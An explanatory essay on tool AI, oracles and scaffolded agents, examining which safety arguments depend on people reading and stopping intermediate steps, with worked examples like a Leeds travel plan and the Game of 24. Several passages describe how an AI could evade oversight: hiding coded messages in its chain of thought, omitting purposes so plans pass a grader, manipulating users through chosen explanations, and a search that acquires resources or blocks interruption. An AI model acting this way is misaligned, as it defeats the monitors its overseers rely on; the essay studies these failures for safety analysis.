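# Which safety benefits of tool AI, oracles and scaffolded agents depend on reviewable intermediate steps

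## What are bounded AI designs, and what counts as an intermediate step?

A bounded design is an AI system that its developers deliberately limit in what it does, knows, optimises or can affect, unlike an agent that receives a goal and pursues it by whatever means it finds. Tool AI, oracles and scaffolded agents are three bounded designs that recur in writing on AI safety. Their advocates give different reasons for thinking them safer than an unbounded agent. Some of those reasons assume that a person can review the work between a request and its result, which depends on where that work happens.

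### Tools, oracles and scaffolded agents

Tool AI works out and presents options, while a person decides and acts. An everyday example is a route planner, which scores several routes and displays the best. The driver then follows it or picks another. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in a 2012 critique that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

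An oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers how people might control and use one. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steve Byrnes contrasts oracles with agents, which might also send emails or control machinery. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, fits the definition of an oracle if it only reports the weather, but Byrnes told a reader that it is an agent if it will also telephone a hospital on request. He added a note in 2022 that the post no longer reflects his thinking, but the distinction is still useful. Tool AI is defined by who decides and acts, and an oracle by what the system can output, so the two categories overlap. A route planner that only displays routes, for example, could count as both.

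A scaffolded agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, passing text between calls and sometimes to tools such as a calendar or a web browser. The program around the model, called the scaffold, mediates between the model and the outside environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). For example, when an agent books a dentist's appointment, the model writes a calendar query, the program runs it and returns the free slots, the model picks one, and the program sends the booking.

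This last design is bounded by the programmer's choices about which tools the scaffold will run and where it will wait for approval. But scaffolding also lets agents pursue goals with much less human oversight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, so using a scaffold does not by itself make an agent bounded.

### Search

Suppose an assistant has to get a speaker to a ten o'clock lecture in Leeds for under £100. It lists a morning train at £120, a night coach at £25, and an evening train with a cheap hotel at £90. It checks each against the budget, drops the morning train and keeps the other two. Then it works out those two plans in more detail. The coach arrives at six, so the speaker would have a four-hour wait after a night without sleep. The evening train leaves a choice of two hotels. The assistant checks the plans again and keeps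 the evening train with the nearer hotel.

This process is search, which means generating candidate answers or plans, evaluating them, and continuing from the better ones. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) divides search into a mechanism that proposes candidates, a mechanism that evaluates them, a test for whether a candidate is a complete solution, and a strategy for choosing which candidate to extend next. It separates evaluation from the completeness test because some earlier accounts had treated them as one. A candidate can look good before it is complete, as the night coach did on price.

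*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that carries out this procedure with a language model. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. At each of the three steps, the program asked GPT-4 for possible next equations from every partial solution it still held. It then asked the model three times to rate each result as sure, maybe or impossible, and kept the *b* best-rated partial solutions for the next step.

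On 100 of the harder games, this method solved 74% with *b* set to five and 45% with *b* set to one. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out one line of reasoning and then its answer. About 60% of those attempts had already failed by the end of the first equation. A bad first move does little damage if the program has kept some alternatives. That reason for the gain still applies, although GPT-4 is now an old model and the percentages are of historical interest.

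### How a model produces text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run. A response is everything the model generates in one call, including reasoning that the user may not see. Chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Systems that routinely produce it are called reasoning systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent capability gains to training models to write explicit steps and letting them process for longer.

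The written steps do a job in the computation. Within a forward pass, information moves through the network's layers in one direction. In the transformer, the architecture beneath nearly all leading systems, the chain of thought is the only route by which a result from a later layer can get back to an earlier one, according to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. So a calculation with enough consecutive steps has to put something into text and take it in again as input. People are in a similar position with long multiplication. Most can manage two small numbers in their heads, and beyond some length they need paper. (How long the unwritten stretch can get is what researchers call opaque serial depth, and it matters for claims about limited capability.)

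### Three places where search can run

Search can run **between calls** to the model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two scaffolds in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In the simpler one, Modular, the model generates one command, the program executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a usage limit. In the other, Triframe, the model first writes a plan. It then generates three commands using the plan and three without it, and scores each of the six twice on a scale from −2 to 2. The program executes the command with the highest average score.

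Triframe's six commands and twelve scores are externalized steps, meaning intermediate results written where something other than the model can read them. A checkpoint is a point where the process waits until a person or program lets it continue. As METR describes it, Triframe has no checkpoint between scoring and execution. Adding one would be easy, because the program already holds the text and controls the next call.

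Search can also happen inside one response, as written reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a reasoning model solving a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. In its chain of thought, the model proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and chooses the coffee bean. Triframe also generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses one, but in the riddle example no program intervened between the candidates and the choice. Someone with access to the text could follow it as it appeared and stop the response, but the model did not have to wait for them.

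Search can also run **inside the network, with no text**. The network would then compare candidates in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and output only the result. Given the request about Leeds, it would return a train time and a hotel. A reader couldn't tell from this output whether the network had considered a coach, or whether it had compared options at all, since it may have reproduced a familiar pattern from its training. Researchers have also built models that reason in a "latent space", carrying numbers from step to step where an ordinary model would carry words. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

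These places are nested inside one another. A scaffold with a checkpoint after every call may call a model that writes pages of reasoning each time, and the model produces each token of that reasoning in a forward pass that includes some unwritten computation. For a real system, one has to ask how much of the search happens at each level.

### Reasoning steps and actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and action, and formally defines the difference. In its cooking example, noticing that there is no salt and deciding to use soy sauce is reasoning, while opening the fridge is an action. The paper starts with the set *A* of operations an agent can perform on its environment and enlarges it to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought, drawn from *L*, has no effect on the environment and returns no observation. It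 only adds to the text that the model works from next. In the question-answering experiments, *A* held only three operations: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer.

Actions remain visible even when the reasoning behind them is hidden. A search query has no effect until a program outside the model executes it, and that program can log or refuse it. Deleting every thought from one of these runs would still leave the list of searches, lookups and answers. In the Leeds case, the hotel booking and the card payment would still be on record if the comparison of trains and coaches had taken place entirely inside the network. These records would not show why the assistant chose that hotel, or what it had considered and rejected.

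A system's action space is the set of outputs and operations it can produce. An oracle's answer therefore counts as an action here too, since it is an output that a person may act on. The phrase "human in the loop" also concerns actions. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that people review and approve actions before the system executes them, which they could do without seeing any reasoning steps.

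### Readable, read, stoppable and true

People who call an AI system's reasoning "transparent" may mean any of four things, and a system can have one without the others.

A step is *readable* if it exists as text that people can understand. A model that has to write down its steps won't necessarily make them readable, because it could in principle give ordinary words private meanings that nobody can decode. Korbak and colleagues think, however, that current models by default write reasoning that people can follow.

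An intermediate step can be recorded without anyone reading it. Triframe produces a dozen scores for every command it runs, and a long task can fill a log that no one opens. One commenter on Byrnes's post made a related objection to oracles, that people who are technically still in the loop may make little difference in practice.

A step is *stoppable* if the reader can intervene before the agent continues. Someone who reads the log the next morning can't stop any of the steps. An automated monitor may be fast enough to flag a response in time for the developer to block it or substitute a safer action. *ReAct* let people edit a thought in the middle of a task, which changes what the agent does afterwards. From here on, step review means reading externalized steps with the power to stop or change what follows. It requires readable text, a reader, and a chance to intervene.

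The hardest property to establish is that the text is a *true* account of the computation. Given the same riddle, a model without chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then explained line by line how a sugar cube fits the clues. Models generate tokens in order, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it, and none of its readable lines is an intermediate step. Text that comes before the answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete representations of the reasoning behind them.

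A record of a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it contains factual errors. For example, a model can write down a false date, calculate from it, and accurately record each step. Yao and colleagues checked 200 question-answering runs by hand and found invented facts or reasoning behind 14% of the correct answers from plain chain of thought, compared with 6% for ReAct. Those are mistakes about the world, and a record that contains them can still show how the model reached its answer. Oversight also doesn't always require a complete and faithful record. Researchers use "monitorability" for a narrower property, which is how well a monitor can infer a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material it receives.

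### The test

The safety claims for bounded designs rest on four kinds of premise, sometimes on several at once:

- **Step review:** someone reads the externalized steps and can stop or change what follows.
- **Limited capability:** the system is unable to work out or carry out a dangerous plan.
- **Myopia:** by training or disposition, the system optimises only the present step or answer and not its later consequences.
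- **Narrow action space:** the system can produce only a small set of outputs and operations, whatever it computes on the way.

We can find out which premise a claim needs by keeping the task, the model's goals and its permissions fixed while moving the search inward, first from between calls into the written reasoning of one response, then into computation that leaves no text. At each stage, we check whether the claim still follows from its premises. For example, the organiser of the Leeds lecture might say of the assistant, "It's safe because I approve every shortlist." That conclusion no longer follows once the shortlist stops appearing. If the organiser instead says, "It's safe because the card has a £100 limit," moving the search doesn't affect the argument, because the limit holds wherever the search runs.

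This test is for arguments, and an engineer could not run it as cleanly on a real system, because moving the search inside the model may also change how the agent performs and behaves. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) covers a scaffold that has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop and report a difficulty before it continues. The scaffold used more cost-weighted tokens than the baseline in every comparison on the benchmarks ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze. The paper says the extra computation plausibly contributed to the better scores, but does not claim to have shown that it did. A stop between calls may therefore change how well an agent performs even if nobody reads the report. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues, on evidence it calls preliminary, that a model's behaviour outside a scaffold is a poor guide to its behaviour inside one, because the inputs,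 outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ. If that is right, a developer who moves the search inside the model has to measure its behaviour again, even if the safety argument still holds in theory.

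## Which safety claims assume that someone reviews the steps?

Four arguments for bounded designs depend on a person or a program reading a system's plans or intermediate steps before it can do harm. Karnofsky wanted a tool to show its user a plan and leave the decision to them. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) proposed that developers supervise the steps of a system's work instead of its final results. In August 2022, Lanham proposed making language models think out loud and checking that reasoning before anything acts on it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that scaffolded agents are safer than other agents if they keep their goals and plans in readable files.

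The reader in each proposal sees different material, at a different point.

| Proposal | Who reviews | What they see | When | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The user | A recommended action, its predicted effects and some alternatives | After the search, before anyone acts | Yes, by not acting |
| Process supervision | Human supervisors, helped by AI tools | The input and result of each subtask | Mostly in design and training | They can reject a step in training; stopping a live run takes a separate checkpoint |
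| Externalized reasoning oversight | Automated monitors, and sometimes people | The model's written reasoning | During a run, before the action | Yes, by blocking the action |
| Language agents | A person or a less capable AI system | Stored beliefs, goals and plans | Before the agent carries out a plan | Yes, by disabling the agent |

### Showing the plan before anyone acts

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes tools and agents as both calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well on *P*. A programmer can turn an agent into a tool, or the reverse, if the calculation is a separate step in the code, as Karnofsky believed it was in nearly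 all existing software. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

Karnofsky had sketched such a program in a 2011 conversation with the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). A loop takes every possible action, predicts its outcome from a fixed dataset, scores the outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score. The program then reports that action through an interface like that of Google Maps. The interface breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions. The user can change the criteria and run the program again, or ignore the result.

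As premises and a conclusion, the claim runs:

1. The system calculates a plan and has no instruction to carry it out.
2. Nothing in the system gives it a reason to mislead the user.
3. The summary tells the user enough about the plan's effects to recognise a dangerous one. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
4. The user rejects the plans they recognise as dangerous.
5. So a highly capable tool is much safer than an equally capable agent.

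The predictions and runner-up plans are intermediate results that the user has to receive in readable form. However, the user gets an account of the search afterwards rather than watching it, and the checkpoint comes between that account and the action.

Two parts of the claim hold even if nobody reads the report. A program with no code for executing plans can't execute one. And if the program really has no goal that the user's reaction could advance, tricking the user would serve no purpose. Neither part is enough alone. If a user follows every recommendation without reading the report, the tool in effect becomes a slow agent.

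Karnofsky expected people to review less over time. A tool that needed more data would at first propose how to collect it and wait for approval. Once a review step had proved to work as intended, developers could let the system skip it. He later described the same approach for whole plans. People would print the plan, question the program about its effects, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry it out by other means, and repeat until the results justified more automation. Review here is partly a way to collect evidence about a system. That evidence would lose much of its value if developers replaced the system with one that searched differently.

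### Explanations that a user can't check

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he objected that the last line of the program, which reports the winning action, looks simple but hides a hard problem. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, told you to move a pawn or lose the game, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a computed rating at the end of each. Similarly, if a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the system predicted.

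Even if Deep Blue logged every position it considered, a user couldn't judge its move from the log in a lifetime. So besides readable steps, Karnofsky's claim requires a short account that a person can evaluate and that omits nothing that would have changed their mind.

Deciding what to leave out of a report requires some idea of what people care about. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. If the program doesn't represent music as valuable, its report might omit this effect even if everything in it is accurate. Listing all the effects doesn't help, because every action has far too many.

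One repair is to have the system prefer plans that its user will understand. Yudkowsky thought this would bring back the motive for manipulation that tool AI was supposed to lack, because the system would choose explanations by their effect on a person. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system answers that they will certainly die of it soon. The person kills themselves in despair, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the system instead scored only the final outcome, it might tell the user something false because believing it would lead them to do what the system rated as good.

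Karnofsky replied that a fixed algorithm could print the plan and answer questions about it, with no goal of its own. He added that ordinary software already does this, since he can use the route map in Google Maps even though a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him. Yudkowsky countered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to question about a recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for such questions, and said he might look into it.

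The route map works because the user already knows what roads and minutes are, and because a bad route wastes an hour. Neither is true of Yudkowsky's protein. But some results are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Yudkowsky mentions that researchers took about thirty years to establish that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in at most twenty moves and to write a program that finds such solutions. Anyone can check one of them by turning the cube. For problems like that, a tool that lets the user check the result before acting on it is a good safeguard, and the user hardly needs to see the search. A laboratory might likewise make a small amount of the protein and test it, though the safeguard would then be a controlled experiment rather than a person reading steps.

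Yudkowsky hoped to keep parts of his own AI designs comprehensible to their programmers, and guessed that this might account for 30% of the trouble. He objected that Karnofsky had assumed it would take no extra effort. He also doubted that developers would require human approval when they could avoid it. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

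### Searches that go wrong before the report

Nick Bostrom raised a related problem in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A powerful search may find a plan that satisfies a formal criterion in a way the user never intended, and displaying the plan doesn't change which plan the search finds. A sophisticated search may also have to plan its own work, including where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. Its plan could then include acquiring more computers or preventing people from interrupting the search. In that case the harm might come before there was any report to read.

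A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply drew a similar contrast between a chess program, which runs a fixed search over a fixed representation of the board, and a system that carries out long research, has new ideas and writes programs for its own internal experiments. The commenter said the second system would be much more useful and potentially much more dangerous.

Karnofsky's definition contains a partial answer. His tool takes its data as fixed, or has a small set of pre-approved operations for getting more, and if it would benefit from anything else, it reports that and waits. If those limits hold, they prevent the search from acquiring extra resources whether or not anyone reads the report, so this part of the claim rests on a narrow action space. Proposals for low-bandwidth oracles go further and restrict the answer itself. Karnofsky's tool could still recommend an unintended plan, and the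 only protection then is the user's ability to judge it.

### Supervising the parts of the work

Ought deals with unmanageable explanations by breaking the work into parts small enough to judge. A developer who supervises *process* divides the task into steps that people understand and supervises each one directly, whereas supervising *outcomes* means adjusting the whole system according to how good its final results are.

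Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. The system clarifies the question, finds candidate papers, and assesses whether each one addresses the question, reports a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, it relaxes the question and searches again. A person can check any of these judgments without knowing whether the final advice is correct.

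Their contrasting case is MuZero, which learned to play chess, shogi and Go at expert level. It shows that dividing a system into labelled components doesn't guarantee reviewable steps. One of its three networks appears to be a model of the world, predicting the state that follows from an action. But training adjusted all three networks together to win games, so the "states" passed between them need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

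The safety claim is:

1. A capable system trained to score well on an outcome measure will eventually game the measure, if that is easier than doing the job.
2. Developers can divide important tasks into short subtasks that each make sense on their own.
3. Supervisors can see what goes into and comes out of each subtask, and can judge whether the component did it well. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
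4. Developers train the components on those judgments and not on final outcomes.
5. So the system can do useful work without an incentive to game outcome measures.

This claim uses review differently from Karnofsky's, in which the user is present for every decision. Process supervisors do most of their work in advance, by demonstrating subtasks and giving feedback on them. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare the resulting trust to that of the engineers behind the James Webb Space Telescope, who trusted it before it had ever unfolded in space because they understood its modules and deployment plan. A process-supervised system might therefore run unattended and keep its safety benefit, provided each component continued to do the job that supervisors had approved. It would lose the benefit if the components merged into one large computation, because there would be no subtasks left to supervise.

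Some of the benefit doesn't depend on separate components. If developers never train a system on long-run results, they never reward it for gaming those results. An AI business adviser trained on a company's eventual profits could learn any trick that raises the reported figure, but one trained to propose what a well-informed supervisor approves of in advance isn't rewarded for such tricks. This is an argument from myopia, and MONA, a later training method, develops it. Ought also favours limiting how much uninterpretable computation and memory each component has, so that less knowledge can build up where nobody can see it. That is an argument from limited capability, as is the related case for building systems from weak components.

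Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the commercial pressure against their proposal. Developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end, that is, by adjusting all its parts together to raise the final score. The parts then lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems and abandoned them for end-to-end ones that worked much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure. If one component proposed a change that improved results but blurred the components' roles, another would evaluate and reject it.

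A commenter asked why anyone running such a system would install an evaluator that rejects improvements. The commenter saw more hope in cost savings. A company building a robot arm could combine general vision and action networks that other customers had helped pay for, instead of training everything from scratch. Outcome-trained systems might also fail in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry even owners who cared nothing about catastrophic risk.

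I find the commenter's argument more convincing as economics than as support for process supervision.

Sharing costs keeps large modules separate, but it doesn't keep the reasoning inside each module in small steps. For example, a general-purpose language model that thousands of companies rent is one such module, and it may do an entire literature review in a single response.

### Reading the reasoning before the action

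Language models were already writing chains of thought to solve problems, and Lanham proposed using the same text for oversight. The plan was to develop tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, build models that pass the tests, and then oversee what those models write. Lanham used "authentic" provisionally to mean whatever would justify confidence that overseers would detect any reasoning they disapprove of.

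The argument is:

1. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts.
2. The text contains any reasoning that overseers would disapprove of, and the written reasoning is what produces the conclusion. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
3. A monitor recognises such reasoning in time to block the action. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
4. So overseers can catch deception or power-seeking before it takes effect, even when the output looks harmless.

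The monitors would be automated and could be simpler than the model they oversee. They would scan for reasoning about deceiving people or gaining power, block the resulting action and raise an alarm. Developers could also have people rate the reasoning and train the model on the ratings, but Lanham warned that this might teach the model to disguise its reasoning, perhaps by hiding coded messages in ordinary sentences.

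This claim depends almost entirely on having a reader. Lanham suggested giving the model fewer layers, so that it could do less consecutive computation without writing anything down, but that capability limit is meant to make the text more complete for the monitor.

Overseers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. If they corrupt a step and the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using that step. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which Lanham posted in July 2023, summarizes work that measured this kind of dependence. The models sometimes ignored their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model. So a developer can't show that one model uses its reasoning on one task and assume the same for every model and every task.

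Some commenters on Lanham's proposal doubted that authentic reasoners would be competitive. One described a "legibility penalty" that arises because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. A person can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. A model that had to justify everything in words would lose such abilities, although the commenter exempted mathematical proof and programming, where the written product can be checked directly. Another commenter replied that success in legible fields like these might be enough to transform the economy, since so much work now happens through text and remote collaboration. This commenter accepted that the penalty would be heavy for a model controlling a fusion reactor, but noted that language models' successes had not been in physical control.

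The penalty threatens the safety claim indirectly. A monitor can still read whatever the model writes, but the penalty gives developers a reason to accept unwritten reasoning if their rivals do. Training on correct conclusions may also make reasoning harder to review, even if the text remains, because it rewards a model for packing more into each word than a human reader would find. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* responds to this danger by looking for designs that put more of the reasoning into text, before designs that reason in activations become the norm. Lanham later grew more worried that ordinary progress would leave written reasoning behind, but still thought a few people should bet on written reasoning continuing. The spread of reasoning systems shows that the bet has succeeded so far in terms of capability.

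Another objection applies even when the reasoning is authentic. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests or spreading pesticides, without intending to harm them. Similarly, an AI system might design a power station that poisoned a region without considering the people who lived there. A monitor looking for harmful intentions would find none, and would have to predict the design's consequences to catch the problem. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty about judging a tool's plans, and having the full reasoning doesn't remove it. Lanham answered that the proposal was aimed at reasoning people would disapprove of, and that other failures would need other remedies. That is fair, but it means the monitor protects much less against harm the model overlooks than against harm it reasons its way towards.

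### Reading stored goals and plans

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their safety claim on what the scaffold stores between calls. By "language agent" they mean a scaffolded agent with one or more files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with such agents in 2023. Each agent started with a written backstory. The program recorded what the agent observed, asked GPT-3.5 which memories were important, and used those to write and revise a plan for the day. An agent called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking other residents for their votes.

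Their claim combines two routes to safety:

1. People give the agent its goal in ordinary language, and the model interprets it sensibly.
2. The program stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as sentences, and feeds them to the model when it chooses what to do.
3. The stored sentences reveal what the agent will do and why. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
4. A person or a less capable AI system reads the plans and disables agents that plan to seek power.
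5. So language agents are less likely to seek power, and people are more likely to catch those that do.

The safety benefit of stating an agent's goal in words doesn't depend on anyone reading the agent's files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded an AI system for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A language agent told to try to win the race would have no reason to do that, provided the model understood the instruction and acted on it.

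Their arithmetic lets us separate the two routes, easier goal-setting and easier detection. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimates, which multiply four probabilities to give the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, assuming that human-level general AI arrives. The product is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Easier goal-setting lowers the first two numbers, and easier detection lowers the third. Their more optimistic illustration gives 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. Restoring the third number to 0.4, as if nobody could read the plans, raises this to about 0.5%. Their more cautious illustration gives 1.9%, and the same change raises it to about 3.7%. Easier detection therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of ten in the optimistic version and about two in the cautious one, and easier goal-setting reduces it by somewhat more in both. They offer these figures only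 to make the argument concrete, so the split shows how the argument is built and doesn't measure risk.

Detection depends on the files containing what the model acts on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an agent built on "GPT-10", a future model that has developed its own goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They think this is unlikely for several reasons. The model has no information that its outputs are driving an agent, so it has no incentive to answer misleadingly. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where anyone could read them. A system such as GPT-4 could also grade every plan for danger, and the program could halt the agent whenever a plan failed that check.

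The claim about missing information fits some scaffolds poorly. METR's simpler scaffold returns the result of each command to the model, which is good evidence that the model's outputs are having effects. The claim about notes also has a gap. If training had built a goal into the weights, the goal would be present at every call, because the weights don't change. The model could then pursue it without a secret note, by reading the ordinary record of the party arrangements to see how far things had got and choosing the next step. Grading the plans would help if the danger showed in their wording or proposed actions, but not if a plan looked harmless and omitted its purpose.

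Written reasoning can misrepresent a model's reasons. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which would then write a justification that never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 had not made the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts. But an agent's memory fills up with other people's opinions. After Sam Moore's day of campaigning, his neighbours' files would contain his arguments for electing him, and the program might feed those into any later decision about the election.

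Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's internal processing remains uninterpretable, and compare it to the neurons underlying a person's stated reasons. But their scaffold guarantees that the stored sentences reach the model. An inspector could delete a goal from the file and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. If it did, that would be evidence that the sentence mattered. To find out whether anything else mattered, the inspector would need evidence about the model itself, because a goal that was never written down can't be deleted from the file.

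## What does a reviewer lose when the search moves inside one response?

Researchers have searched for Game of 24 solutions both with a program that calls a model many times and within a single model response. Because the puzzle is the same, comparing the two methods shows which opportunities for review disappear in the single response.

### One puzzle, many calls or one

When Tree of Thoughts kept five partial solutions at each step, it needed 11 calls to propose equations, one for the first equation and five for each of the other two. It also rated every candidate three times. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 candidates per puzzle and four model runs per candidate, or roughly 280 runs. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) gives a lower average of 109.1 queries, perhaps because it counts a candidate's three ratings as one query.

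A programmer could have made the process wait for a person before any of those calls. Most of the pauses would be useless, such as one before each of the three ratings of "10 − 4 = 6". A pause would be useful at three points, each after the program has rated a round of candidates and before it discards most of them. A person could then read about two dozen equations with their ratings, remove a highly rated one, keep one that the program would have discarded, or add one that the model had missed. The original program didn't pause at these points, but Yao and colleagues suggested that readable intermediate steps would make a model's decisions easier to interpret and give people more opportunity to align it.

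Separate calls also let a developer replace the judge with another model or a person. When Yao and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 rate GPT-4's proposals, the program solved 64% of the games, compared with 74% when GPT-4 did both jobs. With GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating, it solved 31%. The small drop from using a weaker judge is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that a less capable but more trusted system can supervise a stronger one, although judging whether a few small numbers can reach 24 is much easier than judging whether a business plan is sound.

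*Algorithm of Thoughts* put the whole search into one query. The prompt contained five worked examples based on searches that people had written out, including the dead ends. The model imitated the pattern, trying one operation, exploring where it led, then backing up to try another. It solved 71% of the same 100 games, compared with 69% for Tree of Thoughts in the paper's own comparison, and generated about 1,000 tokens per game instead of 5,500. A program could no longer pause the search before the model gave its answer.

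People could still read and use the text of the search. In 3% of the games, the model found a solution but kept searching and never presented it. In another 4%, it had the right steps but garbled the final expression. When people extracted the answers by hand from the finished text, the success rate rose to 78%. In a further 9%, the model ran out of tokens before finding a solution. Someone reading those attempts afterwards could see how the model had used its tokens, but it was too late to suggest a better first move.

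### How models learned to search by themselves

In 2023 Yao and colleagues had already proposed training models on this kind of deliberation, so that the models would weigh several possible next steps. *Algorithm of Thoughts* reports an early version of this training. Further training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 written-out searches raised its success rate on the Game of 24 from 3% to 63%, while the same amount of training on ordinary chains of thought raised it only to 12%.

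OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. The company had trained o1's use of its chain of thought by large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. No programmer has to specify how many candidates to keep or when to back up.

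Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a model might write 13 + 9 = 22, find that the remaining 4, 10 and 22 can't make 24, then go back and try 13 − 9 = 4. It would propose, check and backtrack, as Tree of Thoughts did, but in one continuous piece of text, without waiting for anyone.

The main reason for the change was performance. OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. Those scores are now old, but at the time they justified training models this way.

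Convenience mattered too. To use Tree of Thoughts, someone had to choose a step size for each kind of task, write prompts for proposing and rating steps, and write code to keep track of the tree. Crosswords needed a different search procedure from Game of 24, and extra code to convert filled-in words into letter constraints for the remaining clues. The method also cost $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle. A hundred ordinary chain-of-thought attempts cost $0.47 per puzzle, although at least one of the hundred was right on only 49% of puzzles.

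Some systems still run the search outside the model. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) implements Tree of Thoughts as a program around the model and uses it on the Game of 24. Scaffolded agents also still make many calls, but when each call goes to a reasoning model, the reviewer sees fewer and larger steps.

### What a log can restore

A reviewer loses five things when the search moves from a program they could pause between calls into a single response. Logging the model's raw reasoning restores some of them.

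| What the reviewer loses | Can a log of the raw reasoning restore it? |
|---|---|
| A veto before the next step | No, because the later steps have already run |
| The chance to redirect the search | No, although the reviewer can send a correction and start another search |
| Feedback on single steps | Yes for training later models, no for the current run |
| A view of rejected candidates | Only those that the model wrote down |
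| The record | Yes, if the developer keeps it and the reviewer can get it |

Suppose the assistant that plans the trip to Leeds now does all its planning in one response. The organiser used to see a shortlist and could cross off the night coach before the assistant looked into it further. Now they can refuse only the finished plan. That is often enough, because a refusal at the end still prevents the booking, and Karnofsky's tool AI never gave the user more than a decision at that point. The lost **veto** matters more when later steps build on an early mistake. If the assistant thought the Wednesday lecture was on Tuesday, every fare and hotel room will be for the wrong night, and the plan may still look orderly.

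**Redirection** lets the reviewer use knowledge that the system doesn't have. The organiser might see hotels on the shortlist and remember that the speaker has a sister in Leeds with a spare room. They can still mention this after reading the finished plan, but the assistant then has to search again, and the new search may differ in other ways because models usually generate text with some randomness. An organiser who likes most of the first plan may decide that the correction isn't worth the trouble.

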